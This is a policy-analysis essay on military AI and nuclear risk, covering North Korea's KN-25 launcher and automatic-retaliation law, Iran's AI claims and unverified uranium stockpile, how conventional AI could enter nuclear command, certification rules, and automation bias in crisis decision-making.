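The firing display also included tactical cruise missiles and a 600 mm multiple rocket launcher. Xinhua's *Top DPRK leader attends drone technology exhibition* (2026) gives the launcher's nickname as "Sniper" and repeats North Korea's statement that this was its first public firing. However, 600 mm missiles of this type, which Western analysts call the KN-25, already made up most of North Korea's missile launches over the past two years, according to *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026) from 38 North, a website that specialises in the country. "Sniper" may therefore be the name of a newer version.

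The KN-25 is a more powerful weapon than the term "rocket launcher" suggests. Its rockets are guided in flight, and Militarnyi's *North Korea Receives New Version of 600 mm KN-25 MLRS* puts each one at about eight metres long and almost three tonnes. South Korea's military reported the October firings as about ten projectiles, including short-range ballistic missiles. North Korean state media say the launcher can fire nuclear warheads. When Kim unveiled 50 new launchers in February 2026, he called them suitable for "accomplishing a strategic mission". AFP's *N. Korea unveils new nuclear-capable rocket launcher* (2026) describes this phrase as a common euphemism for nuclear use.

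Most of these launchers would still fire conventional warheads in a war. Each has five tubes, so 50 of them can carry 250 missiles, far more than the number of nuclear warheads North Korea has, according to 38 North. Targets for the conventional missiles would include airbases, missile defences and the radars that locate artillery. In a March 2026 drill, 12 launchers fired one missile each in a single concentrated strike. A salvo like this would suit a conventional attack, but North Korea presented the drill as a lesson in "the destructive power of tactical nuclear weapon".

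This is why it matters that the exhibition put attack drones beside the launchers. The drones are conventional and the launchers are dual-capable, but both would target South Korean and American forces, probably in the first hours of a war. If drones destroyed several radars and 600 mm missiles followed, the remaining radars could track the missiles but not identify their warheads. Seoul and Washington would have to guess whether they faced a conventional bombardment or the start of a nuclear attack.

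North Korean leaders could just as easily make the opposite mistake and read a conventional strike as an attempt to disarm them. A South Korean commander under bombardment has an ordinary military reason to destroy every launcher in range, but some of those launchers might hold nuclear missiles. The exhibition shows that the North Korean leadership treats drones and nuclear-capable missiles as parts of one modernisation effort, though it does not prove that there is a joint plan for them.

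In February Kim also said that the launcher's "super-precision" system "incorporates AI technology and compound guidance". State media had earlier described the missile as "self-steered" and immune to outside interference. 38 North suggests that the description could mean purely inertial guidance, in which a missile calculates its position from its own measured motion, without satellite signals, which an enemy could jam. Inertial guidance becomes less accurate with distance, and the missiles fired in January and March flew about 360 kilometres.

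A radar or optical seeker in the nose could correct the error, and AI could help it recognise the target. But analysts have seen no sign of a seeker on these missiles. The AI might instead be in the launcher's targeting computer, or exist only in propaganda. Sam Lair of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies thinks Kim probably meant ordinary computer support, while Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggests the AI may have been used in manufacturing. Militarnyi reports both views second-hand from the specialist outlet NK News. The launchers are in service, but their AI has only been announced, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

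North Korea is mixing conventional and nuclear roles at sea too. In March 2026 its first destroyer, the *Choe Hyon*, launched 11 cruise missiles that can carry nuclear warheads but would also be useful in a conventional war. The crew reportedly used a "national integrated control system of strategic weapons" for six of them. The name suggests a network that connects national leaders to nuclear-capable weapons on ships, which would make it part of North Korea's NC3. State media's description of the launch is weak evidence that such a network exists and no evidence that it uses AI.

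At its congress in February, the ruling party also endorsed military AI and "special assets" for attacking enemy satellites in an emergency. 38 North expects the assets to rely on electronic warfare at first. If North Korea jammed an American satellite that served both conventional and nuclear operations, the jamming could cause the misinterpreted warning that Acton describes, whether or not it involved AI.

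### The 2022 law on automatic retaliation

North Korea's best-known statement about automation in nuclear war is a law of 8 September 2022. It applies when a hostile attack places the command and control system over the nuclear forces "in danger". A nuclear strike then "shall be launched automatically and immediately" (Lincoln Daily News, *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law*). The strike would follow an "operation plan decided in advance" (Arms Control Association, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

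The clause is meant to deter a decapitation strike, an attack that tries to disable a country's forces by killing its leaders. South Korea has openly planned for precise conventional strikes on North Korean missile launchers and leadership sites. If Kim alone could order a nuclear launch, killing him quickly might prevent one.

Experts disagree about what "automatically" means. Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, writing in APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, compares the arrangement to Russia's Perimeter and expects North Korea to try to build a similar system in the long term. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) argues that Kim would more likely prepare an order in advance for officers to transmit if he were killed or cut off. The strike would be automatic in the sense that nobody would reconsider the decision, but people would still carry it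 out.

The second reading fits the law better. Another clause establishes a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to assist him "in the whole course from decision concerning nuclear weapons to execution". A machine would also need sensors that reliably detect an attack on the leadership, and Lee himself considers North Korea's early-warning system weak. The comparison with Perimeter does not imply full automation either, since most accounts of that system include duty officers in a bunker.

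The 38 North essay sets out five ways Kim could arrange for retaliation without him and describes the 2022 law as closest to the first.

| Model | What happens if Kim cannot give orders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Officers carry out an order he prepared | Kim remains a single point of failure, and the plan is inflexible |
| Devolution | A designated successor decides | The successor might become a rival, or choose not to retaliate |
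| Delegation | Officers settle the details of a strike he has already ordered | He might give the order too early or too late |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may launch under conditions set beforehand | Officers with a poor view of events might launch by mistake |
| Hybrid | Selected units with short-range weapons have some authority, while long-range weapons stay under Kim | The risks of delegation remain in those units |

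None of these models requires AI. A prepared order needs only a working communication link and officers who will obey it. Engineers could automate the transmission with fixed rules, as Soviet engineers did in the 1980s. The word "automatically" is therefore not evidence that North Korea has put machine learning into its nuclear command, and there is no other public evidence that it has.

AI could matter at an earlier step, when someone has to judge whether the command system is "in danger". That condition is vaguer than the ones reported for Perimeter. A conventional missile strike on a bunker, a cyberattack or a report of approaching bombers might meet it. Officials with weak sensors might welcome software that combined scattered reports into one assessment. If the software was wrong, the prepared plan would leave little opportunity to correct the error. There is no sign yet that North Korea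 has adopted AI for this purpose.

North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026, and some coverage confused the revision with the 2022 law. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* presented the automatic-strike wording as an update, although it is nearly identical to what news agencies quoted in 2022. Article 89 of the new constitution, as translated in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026), gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and lets him delegate authority to use them to "the state nuclear command organization". It does not mention an automatic strike. South Korea released the full text in May, and North Korea put it online on 11 November, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026).

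The Institute for the Study of War considers this North Korea's first mention of delegation in nuclear command. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) describes the article as probably codifying an existing practice, which it traces to the 2022 law. The institute seems right about the wording, because the earlier 38 North essay found nothing in that law about delegating launch authority. The practice could still be older than the text, since a government has little reason to publish its wartime arrangements.

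If Kim can delegate launch authority to a group of officials, he has less need for a machine that retaliates after his death. But the institute also notes that mobile nuclear units could lose contact with central command when they disperse. As Kim spreads his weapons among more trucks and ships, he has to place more trust in either the people with them or some automatic arrangement, and 38 North notes that he has replaced his senior commanders unusually often.

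### Iranian claims about military AI

Iran makes broader claims for its military AI than North Korea does. In August 2026 PressTV's *From AI-powered missiles to drone swarms* (2026) reported that the country was "rapidly embedding" AI in missile guidance, satellite-image processing, coordinated drone swarms and integrated air defence. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster, so all four uses count as announced. In October Iran's supreme leader called for more use of AI to strengthen security, according to The National's *Iran's supreme leader calls for greater use of AI to strengthen security* (2026). His call is evidence of Iran's priorities but not of how well any system works. According to the same article, Iran's work on AI in defence has accelerated since its confrontation with Israel in 2024.

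The timing is another reason for caution. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, in a campaign for which American forces used AI. The strikes hit air defences, missile and drone launch sites, and command facilities of the Revolutionary Guard, which runs much of Iran's missile programme. Six months later, Iranian officials had an obvious reason to want to appear to have recovered. They also needed drones that could work through jamming and air defences that could react faster, so it is believable that Iran was doing this work, even if the results are not credible.

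Of the four claims, the one about satellite-image processing is the easiest to believe. Anyone can download object-detection software of the kind Russia uses in its V2U drone, and a small team could train it to find aircraft or launchers in commercial images. A coordinated swarm is much harder to build, because its drones have to exchange information, divide the targets among themselves and adjust when some are shot down. Iran could launch dozens of drones on preset routes without such coordination, and the attack might look much the same from the ground.

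The Nvidia computer in Russia's upgraded Shahed is weak evidence about Iran's own Shaheds, because Russia modifies these drones for its own war. Iran could learn from Russia's modifications, but this is an inference.

The claim about missile guidance has the most bearing on nuclear weapons, but it is also the vaguest. As with China's DF-26, older guidance with fixed rules might be enough. Without a recovered guidance unit or a convincing test, an outsider cannot tell whether a missile uses machine learning or an older guidance computer relabelled as AI.

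Iran's use of AI for surveillance is better documented. A UN fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iranian authorities were using drones and facial recognition to enforce the dress code for women. This counts as deployed AI, but it is police work with little connection to missiles or nuclear operations.

Hackers linked to the Iranian government have also used AI. Google reported in January 2025 that they were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it had observed. They used it to research defence organisations, study software flaws and write text for their campaigns. This use also counts as deployed, although Gemini is an American commercial product and not an Iranian military system. Google found at the time that such models mostly helped hackers work faster, but that may no longer hold because AI has since become much better at finding software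 flaws.

### Iran's nuclear programme after the strikes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, knows much less about Iran's nuclear programme than it did before June 2025. That month Israel and the United States bombed Iran for 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. Strikes also hit nuclear facilities in the war that began in February 2026, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

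The agency sent its latest report to member states on 13 November 2026. The report is confidential, but journalists have seen it. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Since then they have inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, far below weapons grade.

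The main concern is a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, which is a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Inspectors should verify such material every month and have been unable to since June 2025. The figure is therefore an old estimate, not a current inventory. If all of it is at 60 percent, it contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear explosion. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb:

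440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, has similarly warned that Iran's uranium stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. He added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon. Iran would first have to recover the uranium, enrich it further, turn it into metal and build a working device around it.

The IAEA is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it has never seen. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. The agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In March Grossi said a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was probably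 in the same complex.

Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening further attacks, but restated its commitment to resume inspections once conditions allowed. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November. Inspectors cannot rule out a secret programme without access, but Iran has reason to fear that information about its surviving sites would help an attacker bomb them.

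Iran says that its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments maintain that it had an organised nuclear weapons programme until 2003. The November reporting does not establish that Iran has restarted one.

### Dual-use without nuclear weapons

Most of the ways conventional military AI could enter nuclear operations do not exist in Iran, which has no nuclear strike plans for software to revise and no launch orders to transmit. If Iranian officers used a language model to compare courses of action, its use could not spread from conventional to nuclear planning, because Iran has no nuclear planning staff. Three narrower concerns remain.

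AI might help with weapons research by speeding up simulations of explosives and metals, and American and Chinese weapons laboratories already use it in their own research. Such simulations could be valuable to a country that wanted confidence in a design without conducting a detectable nuclear test. But Iran probably kept some of the knowledge from any weapons programme it ran before 2003, and its harder problems are physical ones that software cannot solve, such as recovering uranium from a collapsed tunnel and replacing destroyed centrifuges. No public evidence suggests that Iran uses AI to design a nuclear weapon.

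Iran's missiles are a more concrete concern because they already exist, though for now they are not dual-capable because Iran has no nuclear warhead for them to carry. If Iran built a warhead small enough for one of them, any AI in the missile's guidance could serve a nuclear mission without much change. As with the DF-26, better accuracy would add little to a nuclear strike on a fixed target. Software that helped a missile avoid interceptors would be more useful, because a state with only a few warheads would need them to reach their targets.

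Even if it never builds a nuclear bomb, Iran could also threaten other countries' nuclear forces with conventional weapons. Iranian drones, missiles or hackers could damage an Israeli or American base, radar or network that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. AI would increase the danger if it helped Iran find such targets or get past their defences.

Ukraine's strikes on Russian bomber bases and early-warning radar are the closest precedent for an Iranian attack on a radar. Because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, Russian leaders had less reason to mistake its attacks for preparation for a nuclear strike. Leaders in Washington or Jerusalem would also have less reason to make that mistake about Iran, but only while they are confident that it has no bomb. Iran's uranium has been unverified since June 2025, so a government could become less confident during a war, when it would have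 the least time to check.

### How the two cases compare

The governments of North Korea and Iran both say they have AI in missile guidance. Neither has demonstrated it, and each wants a stronger enemy to believe it. Analysts are sure that North Korea has nuclear weapons but know little about the software in its nuclear command system. They are equally sure that Iran has no nuclear command system, but they do not know where all its enriched uranium is or what condition it is in.

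The consequences of a false claim also differ between the two countries. Even if the 600 mm launcher contains no AI, South Korea still faces a weapon that may carry a nuclear warhead, and most of the danger from mixing nuclear and conventional forces remains. If Iran's AI-guided missiles do not exist, Iran still has a conventional missile force that was already a threat.

Iran's position could also change without any advance in its AI. If it acquired a usable warhead, its existing image-recognition software, air-defence network and missile guidance could all have both conventional and nuclear uses. It would have few weapons and powerful enemies, and the first strikes of February 2026 had already killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. North Korea wrote its 2022 clause out of fear of such an attack. A newly nuclear Iran might want a similar arrangement, and its engineers would have far more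 capable software for it than the Soviet designers of Perimeter had.

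## Why conventional intent does not rule out nuclear application

If Iran acquired a nuclear warhead, some of its conventional software would gain a nuclear use that nobody had planned. A broader version of this argument applies to the four countries that already have nuclear weapons. Their officials describe most military AI as conventional, and they may well mean it. Four premises suggest that this is not enough to keep it out of nuclear operations:

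1. Conventional and nuclear operations need many of the same functions, such as finding targets and comparing options.
2. Engineers can adapt software from one to the other cheaply and without visible signs.
3. Intentions change with governments and crises, and outsiders cannot verify them.
4. Where conventional and nuclear forces share a system, AI in that system can affect nuclear operations without any separate decision to "go nuclear".

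A government could later move conventional AI into nuclear operations because the two uses require common functions, adaptation costs little, and intentions can change. Some conventional AI may also already affect nuclear operations through shared systems. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Common functions

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) makes the broadest case for overlap. Machine learning is another way of programming a computer, and nuclear forces use computers everywhere, so in principle they could use AI everywhere too. Staff who write reports about missiles almost certainly have word processors that complete their sentences, and this is uncontroversial. At the other extreme, Lin considers it absurd to let AI decide to launch. In between are jobs that conventional forces also do, such as predicting which parts will fail, planning a cruise missile's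 route, combining sensor data to detect an air attack, and suggesting courses of action.

Maven already does several of these jobs for conventional commanders. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director on the US National Security Council, gives a similar list for nuclear war in ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *Nukes and AI*. He says AI might detect an attack sooner, recommend options, and show a president which targets other weapons had already destroyed. In Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven for a conventional version of the last job, producing new target lists from damage reports.

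The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes a nuclear role for the AI applications seen in Ukraine and Iran as "an emerging reality". The conventional use of these applications is well documented, but public evidence of a nuclear role still consists mostly of plans and inferences.

The overlap Lin observes between conventional and nuclear forces matters only for functions where a mistake could change a nuclear decision or put nuclear weapons at risk. Both forces use spreadsheets, for example, and nobody considers those a nuclear danger. Even where the overlap matters, two jobs with the same name can differ so much that software that excels at one is useless at the other.

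### One classifier, two jobs

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories, detects 99.9 percent of real targets and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless objects. The share of its alarms that are right is

D × R ÷ (D × R + F × H)

where D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate, R the number of real targets and H the number of harmless objects. If an analyst uses it to search 1,000 objects, of which 200 are real targets, the result is

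199.8 ÷ (199.8 + 0.8) ≈ 99.6%

Now suppose the same classifier watches for a nuclear attack. The sensors record 1,000 harmless events a year, such as space launches and missile tests, and the chance of a real attack in any given year is one in 1,000. On average the classifier raises one false alarm a year and 0.000999 correct ones:

0.000999 ÷ (0.000999 + 1) ≈ 0.1%

About 999 of every 1,000 alarms would be false because attacks are much rarer than targets, even though the classifier's error rates are unchanged.

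These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of an attack. It would presumably be higher in a crisis, but even at one in ten, only about 9 percent of the alarms would be right. A second sensor would help more. If two independent systems with these error rates had to agree before an alarm was raised, about half of the alarms would be right. That improvement would disappear if both sensors fed a single model with a flaw that made it misread both.

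A single classifier would be as reliable in the warning centre as in the target search only if it raised no more than about four false alarms per billion harmless events. Engineers could not confirm that rate by watching real events, because at 1,000 events a year they would wait about 250,000 years for one false alarm. They also have no real attacks on which to measure the detection rate.

Simulated data can also be mistaken for a real attack. In November 1979, a training tape somehow ended up in an operational American warning computer and caused a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have made the same mistake, because a realistic tape contains the same data that an attack would produce. A model trained on simulations might be especially easy to fool, since it would have learned to recognise attacks from similar data. But if it also received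 data directly from the radars, it might have detected that they showed no attack, so the outcome would depend heavily on where the false data entered the system.

This objection is a good reason not to assume that conventional performance will carry over to nuclear warning, but a weaker reason to rule out transfer. A government could still install a classifier that was not good enough for nuclear warning, and officers who had watched it succeed in a conventional war might trust it too much.

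Performance should carry over better to the search for mobile missile launchers, because finding them is much the same task whether the missiles are conventional or nuclear. Launchers are rare, so most alarms could still be false. If only 20 of 100,000 vehicles were launchers, about one alarm in six would be right. But analysts could check the 120 or so images the classifier flagged, whereas a president warned of an attack might have less than ten minutes to decide.

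### Cheap to adapt, expensive to certify

Engineers could turn a program that finds tanks into one that finds missile launchers by collecting labelled pictures of launchers, fine-tuning the model on them and testing it on pictures it had not seen. They could then copy the result to another computer. Chinese researchers did something comparable with text when they used GPT-3.5's summaries to train a model for a classified network.

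None of this would be visible from space. Under traditional arms control, Lin notes, satellites could watch an opponent build submarines and missile silos or test its missiles. Even an inspector in the computer room would have to see the code that was actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose fairly easily. Lin concludes that no agreement to limit military AI could be verified. For the argument here, it is enough that outsiders would probably not notice the change.

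The claim that adaptation is cheap runs into more trouble, at least in the United States. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), amended in 2022, applies to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch or release a nuclear weapon. For the most critical software, a team from a separate organisation also has to look for deliberate sabotage. Several of the rules would be difficult for modern AI to meet:

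- Examiners evaluate the source code itself, which should be intelligible and easy to audit even if a machine wrote it.
- Developers may not use open-source or commercial software unless they have the source code and have fully reviewed it. Some operating systems have separate rules.
- Software must not be able to rewrite its own instructions.
- Only the certified version may enter service, and examiners can compare the two versions bit by bit.
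- The final signal to launch or release a weapon requires two distinct human actions.

A neural network might have only a few hundred lines of readable code, because most of its behaviour comes from its parameters. Developers could not easily avoid the certification rules by calling those parameters data, since the Air Force counts external parameters and data files as software. Lin points out that people generally cannot turn an advanced model's parameters into rules they can understand. A small classifier with frozen parameters would at least not rewrite itself, but a large commercial language model seems to have no realistic chance of certification under the rules as written. Certifying a model could take years or prove impossible, even though retraining it may take only days.

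Certification is a serious barrier close to the weapon. It protects the path from a human decision to the weapon's response, but it would not normally cover an intelligence summary that influenced the decision. The Air Force also exempts aircraft mission-planning software from certification, on the grounds that the operator expresses human intent by entering the target data. AI could therefore propose a target and a route for an operator to type into a certified system, and the system's certification would not be evidence that the proposal was sound.

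A programme that cannot meet a requirement can apply for a deviation, and the requirements themselves can change. Segura reports in *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* that the Air Force gathered more than 80 experts from government and industry for a three-day rewrite of the manual. The manual also does not bind the US Navy, Russia, China or North Korea.

Isolated networks are another partial barrier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) describes a workshop where participants suggested physically separating networks so that AI agents could not spread between them. That would help against an agent or hacker who needed a live connection, but an authorised engineer could still carry a copy of a model across, much as the Pentagon put Claude on classified networks and the PLA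 can run DeepSeek on closed ones.

### Intentions that change

A government can abandon its predecessor's AI policy in a day, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's executive order. Opinions inside a government can also shift quickly. Chris McGuire, a former State Department nuclear arms control specialist, told ChinaTalk that in mid-2021 he suggested the United States promise not to use AI for nuclear decision-making. Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would want to. A year later the government had adopted a policy of keeping a human in the loop. This change favoured restraint, but a later government could reverse it.

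Nuclear policy is also changing. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In March, France's president announced plans for a larger arsenal. In August, Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, said the United States would focus on limited nuclear options it could realistically use to manage escalation. Planners who want more of these options have more reason to want software that can produce and compare them, though none of these developments is evidence of a decision about AI.

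Outsiders know little about how each country is integrating AI into its military, which Vaddi called "a well-kept secret". According to the workshop summary from the Federation of American Scientists, China and the United States each assume that the other is pursuing nuclear AI, and governments may fear that a rival has connected its warning sensors to automatic launch. That fear could make a crisis worse even if it were unfounded.

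People who have worked with nuclear forces often reply that these organisations are too cautious to change quickly. Workshop participants with government experience said that much of the equipment was too old to support AI and that nobody wanted to take risks with NC3. Others disagreed, saying that leaders are often keener on AI than their subordinates. McGuire argued that removing humans from the initial launch decision would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. Vaddi said that the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI, but chose not to.

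This history is reassuring about machines that launch weapons, but much less so about machines that inform people, because the same experts want more of those. McGuire called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning. A cautious organisation could refuse to automate the launch decision and still use AI throughout the system around it.

Perry World House gives a better reason for patience, that armed forces absorb technology slowly. They need years to change their training, doctrine and routines before a new tool makes much difference. This applies best to deliberate changes in nuclear units. Hegseth's order to put new commercial models into use within 30 days of release is meant to speed up adoption elsewhere in the Pentagon, including among some people who work alongside nuclear forces.

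### Shared systems

AI meant to detect conventional missiles may also affect nuclear warning if it is used on an early-warning satellite that serves both purposes. The Pentagon's plan to connect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with its joint command network (CJADC2) could create many more such overlaps. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so AI built into it for conventional strikes could also be used in nuclear ones.

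Sharing can also spread AI through habit. The Federation of American Scientists warns that models could "bleed into other nodes" of NC3 as people use them for purposes their developers did not intend. It adds that AI may blend into core nuclear systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it. For instance, an office might accept a routine software update and find that its search tool now summarises documents with a language model. In 1979, a training tape similarly reached a nuclear warning system without anyone deciding that it belonged there.

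Conventional intelligence, command and decision-support systems shape the information used to make nuclear decisions. Shanahan (2026), in *Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations*, considers this kind of influence potentially more consequential than giving AI direct authority over nuclear weapons. A routine model output could end up in a nuclear assessment even if everyone involved used the software for its approved purpose.

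But a shared connection does not always give AI a way to do harm. The Air Force manual describes a component that converts an arming signal from one digital form to another. If encryption protects the signal and the component cannot interpret it, the component has no safety impact on the signal. By the same logic, AI that chose the route for an encrypted launch order could not turn it into a different order. It could still delay or lose the order, which would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Encryption also does not correct a mistaken intelligence summary, because the summary is wrong before anyone encrypts it.

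An AI could affect an enemy's nuclear forces without being part of a nuclear system. Lin gives the example of an AI authorized to launch non-nuclear attacks on satellites that also support those forces. This would be what Acton calls an incidental attack, but ordered by software, and the attacker might not know that the satellites had a nuclear role.

The fourth premise is therefore right that nobody has to make a separate decision to apply military AI to nuclear operations. But anyone who relies on this premise still has to show that conventional and nuclear operations share a particular system, and that the AI involved can change something that matters to nuclear operations.

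### Risky and harmless uses

Lin lists six conditions that make a use of AI in a nuclear setting less risky: mistakes have minor consequences, industry is pursuing something similar, people have time to review the output, they can check it against a clear ground truth, the rest of the system can work without the AI, and there is an independent way to limit the damage if the AI fails. The conditions have no common scale, so Lin does not combine them into a score. A use that meets more of them is likely to be more sensible.

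Lin does not rate particular systems, but the conditions give roughly these answers for three uses:

| Condition | Predicting part failures | Planning missile routes before a war | Assessing a live attack warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Commercial counterpart | Yes | Partly | No |
| Time to review | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Clear truth to check against | Yes | Partly | Not in time |
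| System works without it | Yes | Yes | Only if crews can still read the sensors themselves |
| Damage can be limited | Yes | Yes, before launch | Only before a response |

Maintenance of the Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, is a current example of the first use. TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wants one AI interface for maintenance data now scattered across 60 systems. The project has only been announced so far, and most of Lin's conditions favour it. A bad prediction might waste a spare part or keep a missile out of service, and technicians can inspect the part before they act.

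AI could strengthen control over nuclear weapons. The Pentagon continuously evaluates the people who work with them for problems such as debt, drug misuse or security violations. Lin suggests that AI could flag cases for human review, or help confirm a person's identity from patterns such as the way they walk. A system that wrongly cleared someone could still be dangerous, so these uses help only if people keep the existing checks.

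None of the six conditions depends on whether the software began as a conventional project, although a long commercial record counts in its favour. The same software can also meet the conditions in one use and fail them in another. Officers who use a route planner months before a war have plenty of time to check its work. If they use it to build a new nuclear option during a crisis, they may have only minutes. Lin also recommends judging AI together with a country's nuclear posture. A mistaken warning is more dangerous for a government that plans to launch vulnerable missiles before enemy warheads land than for one that can rely on submarines and wait.

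### From possible to likely

The potential to use military AI in nuclear operations is distinct from its current use. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that integrating AI into nuclear operations was one concern among many at the Pentagon and was "clearly taking a back seat". The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work, though it continued some nuclear work, such as AI for NC3 cybersecurity.

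Their judgement suggests that the Pentagon is not rushing to move Maven or similar software into its nuclear forces. It is less reassuring about shared systems, because planning and intelligence analysis are two of the main ways conventional AI could influence a nuclear decision. It also covers only American priorities "for the time being", not those of Russia, China or North Korea.

The four premises support the conclusion that conventional AI can acquire a nuclear use, and that an official's description of a system as conventional does not let outsiders rule out a later nuclear use. They do not establish that any government is moving conventional AI into nuclear operations, or is likely to. To show either, an analyst would need evidence that a nuclear organisation wanted a particular tool, could make it work and had permission to use it.

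Some of that evidence could become public, such as a budget that funds a model for a nuclear headquarters or an Air Force decision to loosen its rules on code that nobody can audit. But the stop-work orders that revealed the use of Claude in projects funded by the US nuclear security agency became public only because of a contract dispute. Even inside the government, officials may have trouble judging a proposed transfer. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists workshop in 2025 knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for deciding where AI belongs in NC3, or whether a simpler change would achieve the same benefit with less risk.

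## AI that advises commanders in a crisis

A decision-support system bought for conventional war can affect a nuclear decision without a connection to a nuclear network, because its output can end up in the president's briefing. It filters what leaders see and frames their options. It also shortens the time they take to decide, and they may trust it too much.

### A hypothetical crisis

Suppose the United States and China are fighting a naval war over Taiwan. American commanders use software much like Maven to choose conventional targets, and it has worked well so far. On the third night, satellites detect DF-26 launchers leaving their base. Each launcher could be carrying a conventional or a nuclear missile.

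Thousands of reports arrive that night, and the software shows the commander the 20 it ranks highest. Reports of the launchers' movement are near the top because developers trained the software to find threats to ships. American missiles hit a depot beside the launchers' base two hours earlier, but the report of that strike is far down the list. The crews may only be moving to safety, but a commander who reads just the top 20 would probably conclude that they are about to fire.

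The software then suggests three ways to strike the launchers and estimates how many each would destroy, because its designers built it to match weapons to targets. It does not suggest waiting or calling Beijing. The commander could still do either, but would have to think of it and justify choosing it over strike options that come with estimates.

Planning such a strike now takes 20 minutes instead of most of a day. With more time, a China specialist might have noticed the report about the depot. The specialist is still part of the process, but the file arrives after the strike is over.

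The staff also check the software less carefully than they did on the first day, because it has been right hundreds of times since. A review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy.

The strike destroys six launchers, two of which held nuclear missiles. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States is attacking their nuclear forces and put their remaining nuclear forces on alert. When the president meets the nuclear advisers, the president is told that China dispersed its missiles to prepare an attack and has now raised its nuclear readiness. The first claim came from the conventional targeting software, whose detections were all correct.

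Human staffs also overlook reports, omit options and rush. But if several headquarters run the same software, they may all make the same omission, where separate staffs might have disagreed. SIPRI also warns that recommendations may bias users towards acting if users cannot see the reasoning behind them. Users can lose the skills to work without the software, so a cyberattack that disabled it during a crisis would leave them slower than before they had it.

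### Automation bias among cadets

Automation bias can lead people either to follow a wrong recommendation or to fail to act because the software raised no alarm. Kahn and colleagues tested how often people follow wrong recommendations, and they describe their experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took part. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which used the same task. That survey found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of AI were the most overconfident.

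Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft from partly obscured pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

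On the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public had an 18.2 percent chance, after adjustment for age, sex, AI background and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about as often for either.

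This result is encouraging, but the test was very different from a nuclear crisis. The cadets faced no consequences for a wrong answer, and they could compare the aircraft with a guide. An officer would have no such guide for working out why a launcher had left its base. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference between the groups, but the experiment cannot establish that, partly because the public took the test three years earlier. The cadets were also future lieutenants, so the results may not apply to generals or presidents.

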